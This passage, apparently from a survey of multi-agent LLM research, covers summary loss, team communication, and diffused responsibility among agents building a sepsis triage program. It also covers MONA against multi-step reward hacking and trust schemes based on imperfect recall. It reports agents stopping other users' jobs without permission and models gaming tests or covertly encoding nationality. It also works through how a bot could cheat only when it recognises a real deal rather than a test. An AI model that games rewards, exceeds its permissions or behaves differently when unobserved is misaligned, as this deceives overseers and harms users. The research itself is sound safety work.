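Research tasks rarely have such a compact state. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many findings survive when agents work in a tree and send summaries up to a main agent. The September 2026 paper models the number that arrive from N findings through k levels of summary as

Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1−δ).

Here C is the chance that a single item survives one summary, μ is the chance that a sub-agent's work matches what its parent asked for, and δ measures how quickly retention falls as more items compete. He estimates C = 0.571 from 600 records of research agents, μ = 0.939 from 1,012 records of multi-agent systems, and δ = 0.34. With 100 findings, about 12 reach the final answer if one agent reads everything, and about 6 if there are two levels. Each extra level keeps 53.6 percent of the findings that would otherwise reach the final answer.

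The exponent of N is the same for every number of levels, so smaller contexts don't help in this model. Two summaries of ten items each have the same combined crowding penalty as one summary of a hundred items, and the second summary adds a loss of its own. In the ledger model, by contrast, a fresh context lowers the risk at each later step. C was also measured indirectly, by checking whether an agent's next turn mentioned a search result. A result that the agent sensibly ignored counts as lost, so each level may lose less than this measurement suggests.

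According to He, extra levels keep the main agent's context cleaner. If each item that enters it has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, 100 items have a 13 percent chance of all being correct, while ten summaries have an 82 percent chance. This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than one finding. Extra levels can also save money, because a single agent rereads its growing context. He estimates that two levels deliver more than one level for the same spending once a task has about 400 findings.

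Errors do get into summaries, and *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether later agents can correct them. Suppose an order contains 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. An agent wrongly accepts that the pens together cost $27 and arrives at $55. Its note to the next session records the $55 but not the items. Someone then points out that the pen subtotal is wrong, without giving the right one.

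With the most compressed notes of this kind, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right total, and padding the notes with extra text made no difference. With notes of similar length that kept the items and dropped the total, both models recovered it at least 99 percent of the time. Kwon wrote those notes by hand from known sources. When a model wrote them from a single prompt, recovery was between 49 and 88 percent with a weak model as the writer and reached 100 percent with a frontier model.

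A wrong note could be worse than an empty one. Given an empty note, Llama and Grok always declined to answer. Given the note with the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17 percent of the time and Grok 57 percent. Four of the eight models Kwon tested had this problem, and the other four declined in both cases. But when the output format required a number, even those four repeated the note's error in 72 to 100 percent of cases. In a chain, each agent builds on the previous one's note, so one such error can spread through many later steps.

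### Lost information and bad equilibria

A chain can choose worse than a unified agent because its messages are too short to carry all the useful context, or because its agents have settled on a poor way of using them. The loss from short messages is the difference between the best result possible with the full context and the best result possible with messages of the permitted length. It resembles the value of recall for a forgetful agent. The loss from poor use is the difference between the best result possible with those messages and the result of a sub-agent equilibrium.

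Suppose a note has room for either conclusions or sources, and the reader's routine is either to copy conclusions or to recompute them. With the payoffs of the A and B example, recording sources and recomputing is worth 2. Recording conclusions and copying them is worth 1 and, like BB, is a sub-agent equilibrium. In that equilibrium the note omits the sources, even though they would have fit in place of the conclusions.

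The theorems don't cover this kind of failure because they compare the best possible uses of two bodies of information. Ao and colleagues note that their reduction to a single choice of message works only when all the agents draw on the same evidence. When agents have private signals, the design becomes a team problem like Witsenhausen's, where poor coordination accounted for most of the linear rules' loss.

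The experiments mostly measure lost information, the effects of long contexts and ordinary mistakes. Tran and Kiela's gap also includes the effects of dividing the budget and planning the steps. Anchan and Sen's h includes any harm from a reader that misuses a good note. Kwon's bad notes were not part of an equilibrium, at least if the goal was to be able to correct the answer, because changing the note fixed the problem without new instructions for the reader.

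To find a bad equilibrium, an experimenter would have to change the writer's rule alone, then the reader's alone, then both, and look for a gain that appears only when both change. None of these studies did this. Ao and colleagues came closest when they replaced the prose in their three-agent relay with a list of four probabilities, which raised accuracy on 50 questions from 58.1 to 75.2 percent. But they changed what the first agent wrote and how the last agent chose at once, so the result doesn't show whether either change alone would have helped.

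## Parallel specialists, missing reports and diffused responsibility

A scaffold can also run several agents side by side and have them report to a coordinator or to each other. In a chain, the agent that writes a summary has at least seen what it leaves out. When agents work in parallel, the relevant facts may be split among them, with none seeing them all, so each has to decide what to report without knowing what the others found.

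### What a report has to contain

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe a case where one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the seller delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each connector is equally likely in both. If each agent reports the probability of a match, both correctly say 50 percent, and the coordinator learns nothing about whether the connectors match. If each agent instead uses one bit to report which connector was ordered or delivered, the coordinator can tell whether they match.

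Probability reports are enough when the agents' observations are independent given the true answer, as with three sensors that make separate errors about the same machine. They can fail when the answer depends on how the observations fit together, as with the hospital's two power supplies. In a test with orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the underlying specifications got all 60 right. The two Qwen models in the test reported exact probabilities, so their errors came entirely from the format of the reports.

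An agent may also not know which fact to send. In another test, one agent held a table of repair decisions and a second held the error code to look up. With a 64-token limit on messages, the Qwen models answered all 100 questions when the agent with the error code spoke first, but 74 when the agent with the table had to send rows without knowing the code. Sending the error code first no longer helped once Chu and Shen compressed the whole table to fit the limit.

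A model can receive a complete message and still use it badly. Given a full table of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it answered all 25 after Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason.

### Equally accurate reports with different consequences

Ao and colleagues consider a coordinator that can open the original records after reading the reports. In their example, a service centre has twelve appointments but staff for only eleven. Each appointment may have an outside provider who could take it, and a specialist reads the record that names the provider. The specialist can report whether one particular provider is available, or whether anyone is. Both reports are accurate and one bit long. If the specialist reports that the particular provider is available, the coordinator has a complete plan. If it reports only that someone is available,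 the coordinator must still open the record to find out whom to book.

Suppose that each appointment, independently of the others, has a 40 percent chance that nobody is available and a 10 percent chance for each of six providers to be the only one available. Ao and colleagues' formula then gives the average number of records the coordinator has to open.

| Instructions to the twelve specialists | Records opened later |
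|---|---|
| All report on one particular provider | 0.51 |
| All report whether anyone is available | 1.00 |
| Ten report on a particular provider, two on whether anyone is available | 0.39 |

If all twelve report on a particular provider, there is a 28 percent chance that every answer is no. In that case, the coordinator opens records until it finds a provider, which takes 1.8 on average. If two specialists report general availability instead, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one says yes, and the coordinator then needs to open only that record. Identical specialists therefore do best with different instructions.

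A designer could find this arrangement by changing one specialist's instructions at a time, because each step towards it lowers the average, but the coordinator has to know about each change. If a specialist starts reporting general availability while the coordinator still takes "yes" to mean that a particular provider is available, the coordinator will book people who aren't available. When neither side can change the other's rule, the first arrangement in the table is a sub-agent equilibrium, although the third is better.

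Ao and colleagues prove that these two kinds of report are enough for a broad class of allocation problems in which extra providers never hurt. If a report can have more than two values, both kinds also name the most likely providers individually. With 128 appointments and a shortage of 32, the best mix of the two kinds requires 24.1 record checks on average, compared with 32.0 or 34.6 if all the specialists use the same kind of report.

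Choosing the reports that most often let the coordinator finish immediately can leave it with a lot of work in the remaining cases. Suppose there are 100 appointments and a shortage of one. Each appointment has a 10 percent chance of an outside provider, who could be any of 100 people. Reports on particular providers let the coordinator finish the plan immediately as often as possible, but it still opens 9.1 records on average. If the specialists report only whether anyone is available, the coordinator never needs to open more than one.

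In a small test of reviewing in the same study, a language model proposed plans for eight service assignments and got five right. A reviewer who saw only the reports the planner had used also got five right, while one who could open the records got all eight. The first reviewer could not have done better on average, because the planner was already making the best possible use of the reports.

### TeamGym

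In these examples, someone worked out in advance which facts the decision required. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) do the same in *TeamGym* for problems based on contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software. They look for a set of facts, which they call pivotal information, that together support the correct decision but no longer do so if any one is missing. A model checks this by trying the problem with all the facts and then leaving out each one in turn.

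Park and colleagues then run each problem in three ways:

- One model receives all the pivotal facts and decides.
- Each member of a team receives one pivotal fact. A coordinator questions them one at a time and decides.
- The team works in the same way, but each member receives source material that contains its fact and has to find it.

Across eight models and twelve sources, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower in the second condition than in the first, and a further 19.9 points lower in the third. The first drop comes from the split, since the facts are the same in both conditions. The second drop partly reflects the difficulty of finding facts in long documents, which a single agent would also face. Park and colleagues checked that GPT-5.5 could solve every problem at least once when it had all the facts. This check may slightly favour the first condition.

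Some facts went missing because the coordinator asked narrow questions. On finance problems, teams did better when members took turns and responded to the whole problem than when a coordinator questioned them. The advantage was 17.8 points when each member held one fact, and 31.4 points when one member held all but one of the facts. Almost every member who held a fact spoke, but a specific question might draw out only part of what they knew. The extra advantage largely disappeared when Park and colleagues listed the topics each member knew about and told members to report on all of them.

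Unnecessary messages could do even more harm. In one set of tax problems, everyone answered at once, including members who had source material but no pivotal facts. The team succeeded 21.2 percent of the time, but when Park and colleagues deleted those members' messages and had the model decide again, the rate rose to 68.9 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether the messages were misleading or just made the discussion too long.

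Models in a group may also give too much weight to the facts they all share. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that discuss a choice and then vote. The shared facts favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favour the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other Claude models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

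The vote can also keep a group at the wrong answer. If all four members plan to vote for it, one member who switches doesn't change the result, so the unanimous vote is a sub-agent equilibrium. A member could still change the result by persuading the others during the discussion. Anthropic compares the groups' failures to those of people, who often keep such facts to themselves or don't insist on them.

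Agents may withhold information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models that were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. The study automated one side of the communication to separate unwillingness to share from lack of skill, and found that several capable models withheld information. Small incentives for sharing helped those models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill.

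### Training a team to share facts

Park and colleagues also trained small Qwen models on these problems with reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on GPT-5.5's score for the final decision. In the first experiment, they used problems from one collection of contracts to train a coordinator and the members it questions, then tested both on merger agreements.

| | Before training | After joint training |
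|---|---|---|
| Score on contracts | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Contract problems in which the coordinator questioned everyone | 81% | 100% |
| Score on merger agreements | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Merger problems in which the coordinator questioned everyone | 20 of 26 | 26 of 26 |

On merger agreements, the trained models still questioned everyone, but their decisions were no better. The score on contracts may also be somewhat too high, because Park and colleagues used the same problems both to choose which version of the trained models to keep and to score it.

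They also tried training the members first and then the coordinator, freezing the other part each time. This reached 23.3 percent on contracts, about the same as joint training, and again brought no gain on merger agreements. Separate training therefore didn't get stuck at a worse result here, although a single run of each method isn't enough to tell how often it would. The two methods did produce different routines. The coordinator's questions averaged 12.5 words after joint training and 48 words after separate training, when the first question usually copied out the whole problem.

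The second experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose who spoke next or ended the discussion and made the decision. Training raised the score from 21.9 to 41.1 percent on one set of finance problems. On another set, training on problems with two or three members raised the score from 33.5 to 41.1 percent on new problems with four members.

Park and colleagues then had the model from before training and the trained model each decide from discussions recorded before and after training. The later discussions added about seven points whichever version decided, but the trained model decided no better than the earlier one when both read the same discussion. On the first set of problems, more of the pivotal facts came up after training. On the four-member problems, more members spoke after training, but there was no clear increase in the facts they shared.

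### Which tasks gain from more agents

Splitting work among real models sometimes helps, even though splitting information can only hurt an ideal decision maker. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or both reported and debated. All the arrangements had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent's score.

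| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, and a coordinator could combine the results. A single agent searched one source after another and covered less. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. One agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and spent part of its fixed budget on messages about these steps.

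Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call this a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of the software and command-line comparisons. But adding agents doesn't always help below the threshold. A single agent scored below it on the command-line tasks, yet a team with a coordinator did 19 percent worse. The full statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

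A team may still do better than one agent with the same information if talking lets the agents notice mistakes. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent that had all the information. The team's members shared a reward, but each had a different part of the information. On problems of assigning tasks to workers, GPT-5.1 earned 80 percent of the maximum reward as a team and 92 percent alone. GPT-4.1 mini earned 50 percent as a team and 41 percent alone, mostly because the single agent more often proposed plans that broke the rules. But on a menu-planning problem, GPT-4.1 mini earned 12 percent as a team and 95 percent alone.

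### When nobody checks the whole system

A team can also choose differently from a single agent even when its members could have found all the relevant facts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Reaching 95 percent means treating at least 27 of them, and even if everyone else is discharged, the average cost is $1,445 per patient.

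In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. They all used the same model and shared their files. With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

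More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues also had the models build a news recommender that had to balance gaining readers against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Because the two goals conflict, the less safe programs also had lower costs or more readers. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it shows how a fully informed and aligned decision maker would handle the conflict.

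They attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a team allow a harm that any one of them would have stopped alone. Another model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams that used Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent. Some agents noticed a harm and left it to others or explained it away.

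The next table combines all five models. The middle column shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of this gain disappears after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
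| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both the lead and the document | 31.8 | 62% |

The 84 percent is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the records had access to each run's result. Trying to fix the program is also so close to making it safer that it was bound to explain some of the gap. The effect of the safety lead is stronger evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues changed only who was responsible. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

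A simple model shows why it helps to name one agent. Suppose the shared payoff rises by 10 if at least one of eight agents checks the whole program, and each check lowers it by 1. If one named agent checks, the payoff is 9. If eight copies decide independently with the same probability, their average payoff is highest when each checks 28 percent of the time, and it is then only about 7. It is lower because sometimes nobody checks and sometimes several do.

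But a team in which nobody ever checks is not in a sub-agent equilibrium, since any agent could raise the payoff from 0 to 9 by checking. If the agents all wanted a safe program and knew a check would help, one of them should have checked. So the failures look more like a change of objective, in which each agent tries to complete its own module as instructed. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this can be sensible, because agents that go beyond their assignments can cause harm too.

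Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but none closed the gap consistently across models. They had agents review each other's work, appointed special reviewers, and had the manager review everything, with both ordinary and safety-focused instructions. They also told every agent it was personally responsible for safety, or required agents to report concerns to the manager.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any file, with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious within their own modules. The combination also brought most of the recommender teams close to the single agent, though an 8-point gap remained for Opus 4.6. When teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting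 proposals, some for unethical projects, an independent ethics lead raised their ethics scores above the single agent's.

### One agent for each user

Responsibility for the whole is even less clear when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, in four settings where the users' requests competed for something they shared. The table shows how close Opus 5 came to the best possible result in two of them.

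| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | 92% | 81% |

Each agent in these teams had its own user's goal and initially saw only that user's request, so the teams are not sub-agents of a single decision maker. An agent might lower the group's total by serving its user well. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but those runs usually had higher totals. Opus 5 never stopped or shrank another user's job without permission.

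Conflicting goals explain only some of the losses. In the computing example, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own raised the total at every team size. In a setting where agents placed group orders and bookings, one user made a special request. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had it in context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent in an ordinary rerun.

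In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients whose information arrived over several calls. When teams failed, it was often because they didn't act on facts they had. In 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time. The teams' success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71 to 95 percent when they were told more clearly to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish before ending the call. The single agent reached 84 percent without these instructions.

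### Coordination in swarms

Larger groups can work well when agents don't depend on each other's results. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately in assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. They had only 12 flaws in common, so running both methods found more than running either alone. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

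Agents had more trouble when their work had to fit together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a fantasy game. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes that they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed more of their changes, mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes into the game. All the games were poor, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

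The agents' similarity caused problems too. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

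## Splitting or forgetting on purpose

Designers usually want the parts of a system to choose as a unified agent would. But if the reward is slightly wrong, a unified agent may find a plan that exploits the error over several steps, and splitting the agent can remove its reason to start the plan. Forgetting can also be useful, because people may trust an agent more if it can't tell when cheating would be safe.

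### Rewarding each step separately

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose such a split in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer doesn't want, through two or more steps that earn it only in combination.

In one task, a language model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a small reward if the tests are correct and a larger one for the share of tests the program passes. Nobody checks whether the tests cover the whole problem. Suppose correct tests are worth 0.1 and passing all of them is worth 1. A model that writes thorough tests and an honest program that passes 80 percent of them earns 0.9, while a model that writes the same easy test ten times and a useless program that passes it earns 1.1.

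Giving the two steps to separate sub-agents doesn't help if both receive the total reward. The second sub-agent sees the tests and takes advantage of easy ones, so the first gains by writing them. By the one-shot deviation principle, sub-agents that choose best actions at every step reach the unified optimum, which here is the hack. MONA therefore changes what each step is trying to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to maximise

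rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor. MONA trains it to maximise

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but it must give its approval without seeing what the action leads to. In the example, the test-writing step now earns 0.1 for either set of tests, so training gives it no reason to prefer easy ones. If the overseer adds 0.2 for good coverage, the step has a reason to write thorough tests.

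Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to use its current action to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers in the tests. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough to judge one at a time.

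### Comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

| Task | The hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write tests that a useless program passes | Higher training reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower training reward, better results on hidden tests |
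| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Average reward above 0.4 | Average reward of about 0.4 |
| Push one box into a hole | Block the camera and push in two | Hack in 91.5% of runs | Hack in 0% of runs |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary programming model answered a sorting problem with the same test written ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Farquhar and colleagues had told both models to act as bad programmers, because the problems were so easy that the models would otherwise have had little left to learn.

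In the loan task, the second step saw only the summary, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model did better by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's reward but hardly affected the MONA model's.

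Training also made the ordinary model's two steps work better together. Early on, a frozen copy of the original model could use the slanted summaries about as well as the trained model could. Later, the trained model used its own summaries better than the frozen copy did. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left it out. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

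The camera task uses a small grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the run ends if the camera sees a box go in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the original team's released data. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended, in 99.9 percent of runs, compared with 7.7 percent for the ordinary agent. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always hacked, the agent unlearned the hack, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering one.

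A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but went back to competing and ended up with the same strategy as agents trained with MONA.

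### Good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise

MONA removes some good plans along with the hacks because the overseer may not be able to tell which are which. Suppose the first step can start one of three plans, none of which gives an immediate reward.

| Plan | Overseer's estimate | Later reward | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brilliant but puzzling | 2 | 10 | 10 |
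| Hidden hack | 2 | 12 | −5 |

An agent trained the ordinary way chooses the hack, and one trained with MONA chooses the familiar plan. If the hack isn't available, the ordinary agent finds the brilliant plan, while the MONA agent still chooses the familiar one, which is worse by 4. Farquhar and colleagues give a real example from Go, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

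Better approval from the overseer can recover much of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal strategy if the overseer's estimate always equals the future reward under optimal play. If the estimate equals the future reward a human expert would get, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it compares every action by the reward that would follow if the expert then took over. But it can't discover a plan that needs several unusual steps in a row if the expert wouldn't continue it.

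The overseer doesn't have to be very accurate. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and let the agent consider rewards several steps ahead. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps at which the agent did the task well without hacking. Looking further ahead generally made the agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but this pattern doesn't always hold. They also constructed a problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91, while one that considers two earns −91.

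In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect hacks and correct the reward. They expected this to change as models became harder to supervise. Training against a monitor can also backfire, because a model may learn to hide its hacks from the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

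### Approval based on results

An overseer could try to improve its estimates by running the plan and looking at the result, but this can bring the hack back. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval. The summary-writing step learned to slant its summaries so that nationality influenced the frozen model's decisions without the model detecting it.

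Asking a better forecaster has a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on how much reward the agent will get. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why, and the overseer would then approve the hack. The overseer gets the safest estimates by asking whether they could finish the task themselves after the agent's action, but this also rules out the most plans. At the other extreme, running every plan to the end and approving whatever earned a high reward is ordinary reinforcement learning.

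Heath tested approval from a learned model in the camera task. One classifier predicted whether an action was part of intended behaviour, another predicted whether it was part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything never gets the chance to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

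### Selection over whole runs

The approval part of MONA resembles Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. The other part is the older idea of a myopic agent, which cares only about its immediate reward. A myopic agent seems safe because it has no reason to give up anything now to gain power or reward later. But training each step myopically doesn't guarantee that the resulting system is indifferent to the future.

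A system can learn far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted training. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training only rewards predicting the next token. They cite Richard Ngo, who warned in 2020 that a model trained myopically might still learn to plan. A model that has gained lasting goals from other training may carry out a multi-step hack that MONA never rewarded.

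Selecting among trained models can have the same effect, even if no step plans ahead and training never rewards the first step for helping the second. In the programming example without approval for coverage, the first step is indifferent between thorough and easy tests, so chance may determine which kind it learns to write. Suppose 5 percent of training runs produce a model that writes easy tests. If a developer trains 20 models and keeps the one with the highest total reward, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of them writes easy tests. In that case, the developer picks such a model because it earns 1.1 instead of 0.9.

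Developers select models this way when they compare training settings or saved versions by their final scores. To keep MONA's protection, they would have to select models by something other than total reward, such as hidden tests or the overseer's judgment of each step. Approval that gives a definite reason to prefer thorough tests also helps, because fewer runs then drift towards easy tests.

### Alice and the investment bot

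MONA changes each step's objective. A designer can also change what the agent knows at each step. Berker and colleagues give an example in which forgetting makes an agent trustworthy. Alice can walk away or let an investment bot handle a small amount of her money, ε. If she uses the bot, she starts with a free trial, and the real deal follows if the bot cooperates in the trial. The bot can cheat in either the trial or the real deal.

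| What happens | Bot's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | ε |
| The bot cheats in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| The bot cooperates in the trial and cheats in the real deal | 3 | 0 |
| The bot cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the bot can't tell the trial from the real deal. If it cooperates with probability p each time and Alice stays, its expected payoff is

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

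which is highest at p = 1. A bot that always cooperates also has no reason to cheat just once. Half of its decisions are in the trial, where cheating earns 0, and half are in the real deal, where it earns 3. Cheating is therefore worth 1.5 on average, while cooperating is worth 2. Alice can expect cooperation, so she stays and gets 1.

Now suppose the bot has perfect recall. It knows when the trial is over, so if Alice stays, it cooperates during the trial and then cheats. Alice predicts this and leaves, which lowers the bot's payoff from 2 to 0 and hers from 1 to ε. The extra memory hurts the bot because Alice responds to what it can remember. In a problem with no other players, extra memory can't lower the best achievable payoff.

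The bot would earn 3 if it convinced Alice that it forgets but secretly remembered, so forgetting creates trust only if she can verify it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests using a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner and lets outsiders check which program is running. A program running there could delete what it has learned after using it. However, researchers have extracted secrets from this hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

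Schlegel and Sun also apply the idea to the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying, but after inspecting it has no need to buy it. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the buyer and the price is 6. If the buyer's agent can inspect it and is certain to forget it unless the buyer pays, the sale can go ahead and the buyer gains 4. A buyer who remembered everything could keep the full 10 without paying, so the seller would not show the information.

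### Tests that an agent can't recognise

Developers can use the same principle to test AI systems. Tewolde and colleagues describe running an agent in a simulation to check whether another copy will be trustworthy in the real world. The real copy doesn't remember the simulation, so the copies together resemble one agent with imperfect recall. Berker and colleagues connect their example to work by Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues, who found that in games that depend on trust, everyone can benefit when other players can simulate an agent. They also cite *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen, on testing agents before deployment.

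Alice's bot would not always cooperate if cheating in the real deal earned it more than 4, twice what it gets for cooperating. If cheating earned 5, for example, it would do best by cooperating five sixths of the time. More generally, with k trials that look like the real deal, always cooperating is best for the bot as long as cheating earns at most k + 1 times as much as cooperating. If cheating earned 100, the developer would need 49 trials.

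More trials also have a drawback, because with two or more, always cheating becomes a causal equilibrium, like always leaving for the driver with three exits.

The argument also assumes that the copies share a goal. A copy that cheats in a simulation may cause a different copy to lose the real deal. If each copy cares only about its own reward and gets nothing in a simulation, cheating there doesn't reduce its reward, so it might as well act as if every deal were real.

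### Suspecting a test and recognising one

A capable model may guess that it is in a trial, but this helps it cheat only if it is less suspicious in real deals than in trials. A bot that suspects a trial 95 percent of the time in both can't tell them apart. If it cheats whenever a deal seems real, it passes the trial 95 percent of the time and then earns 2.05 on average in the real deal. Its expected payoff is 0.95 × 2.05, or about 1.95, less than the 2 it gets by always cooperating.

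Suppose instead that a deal seems real to the bot in a fraction x of trials and a fraction y of real deals. If it cheats whenever a deal seems real, it earns (1 − x)(2 + y) on average. This is more than 2 when

y > 2x/(1 − x).

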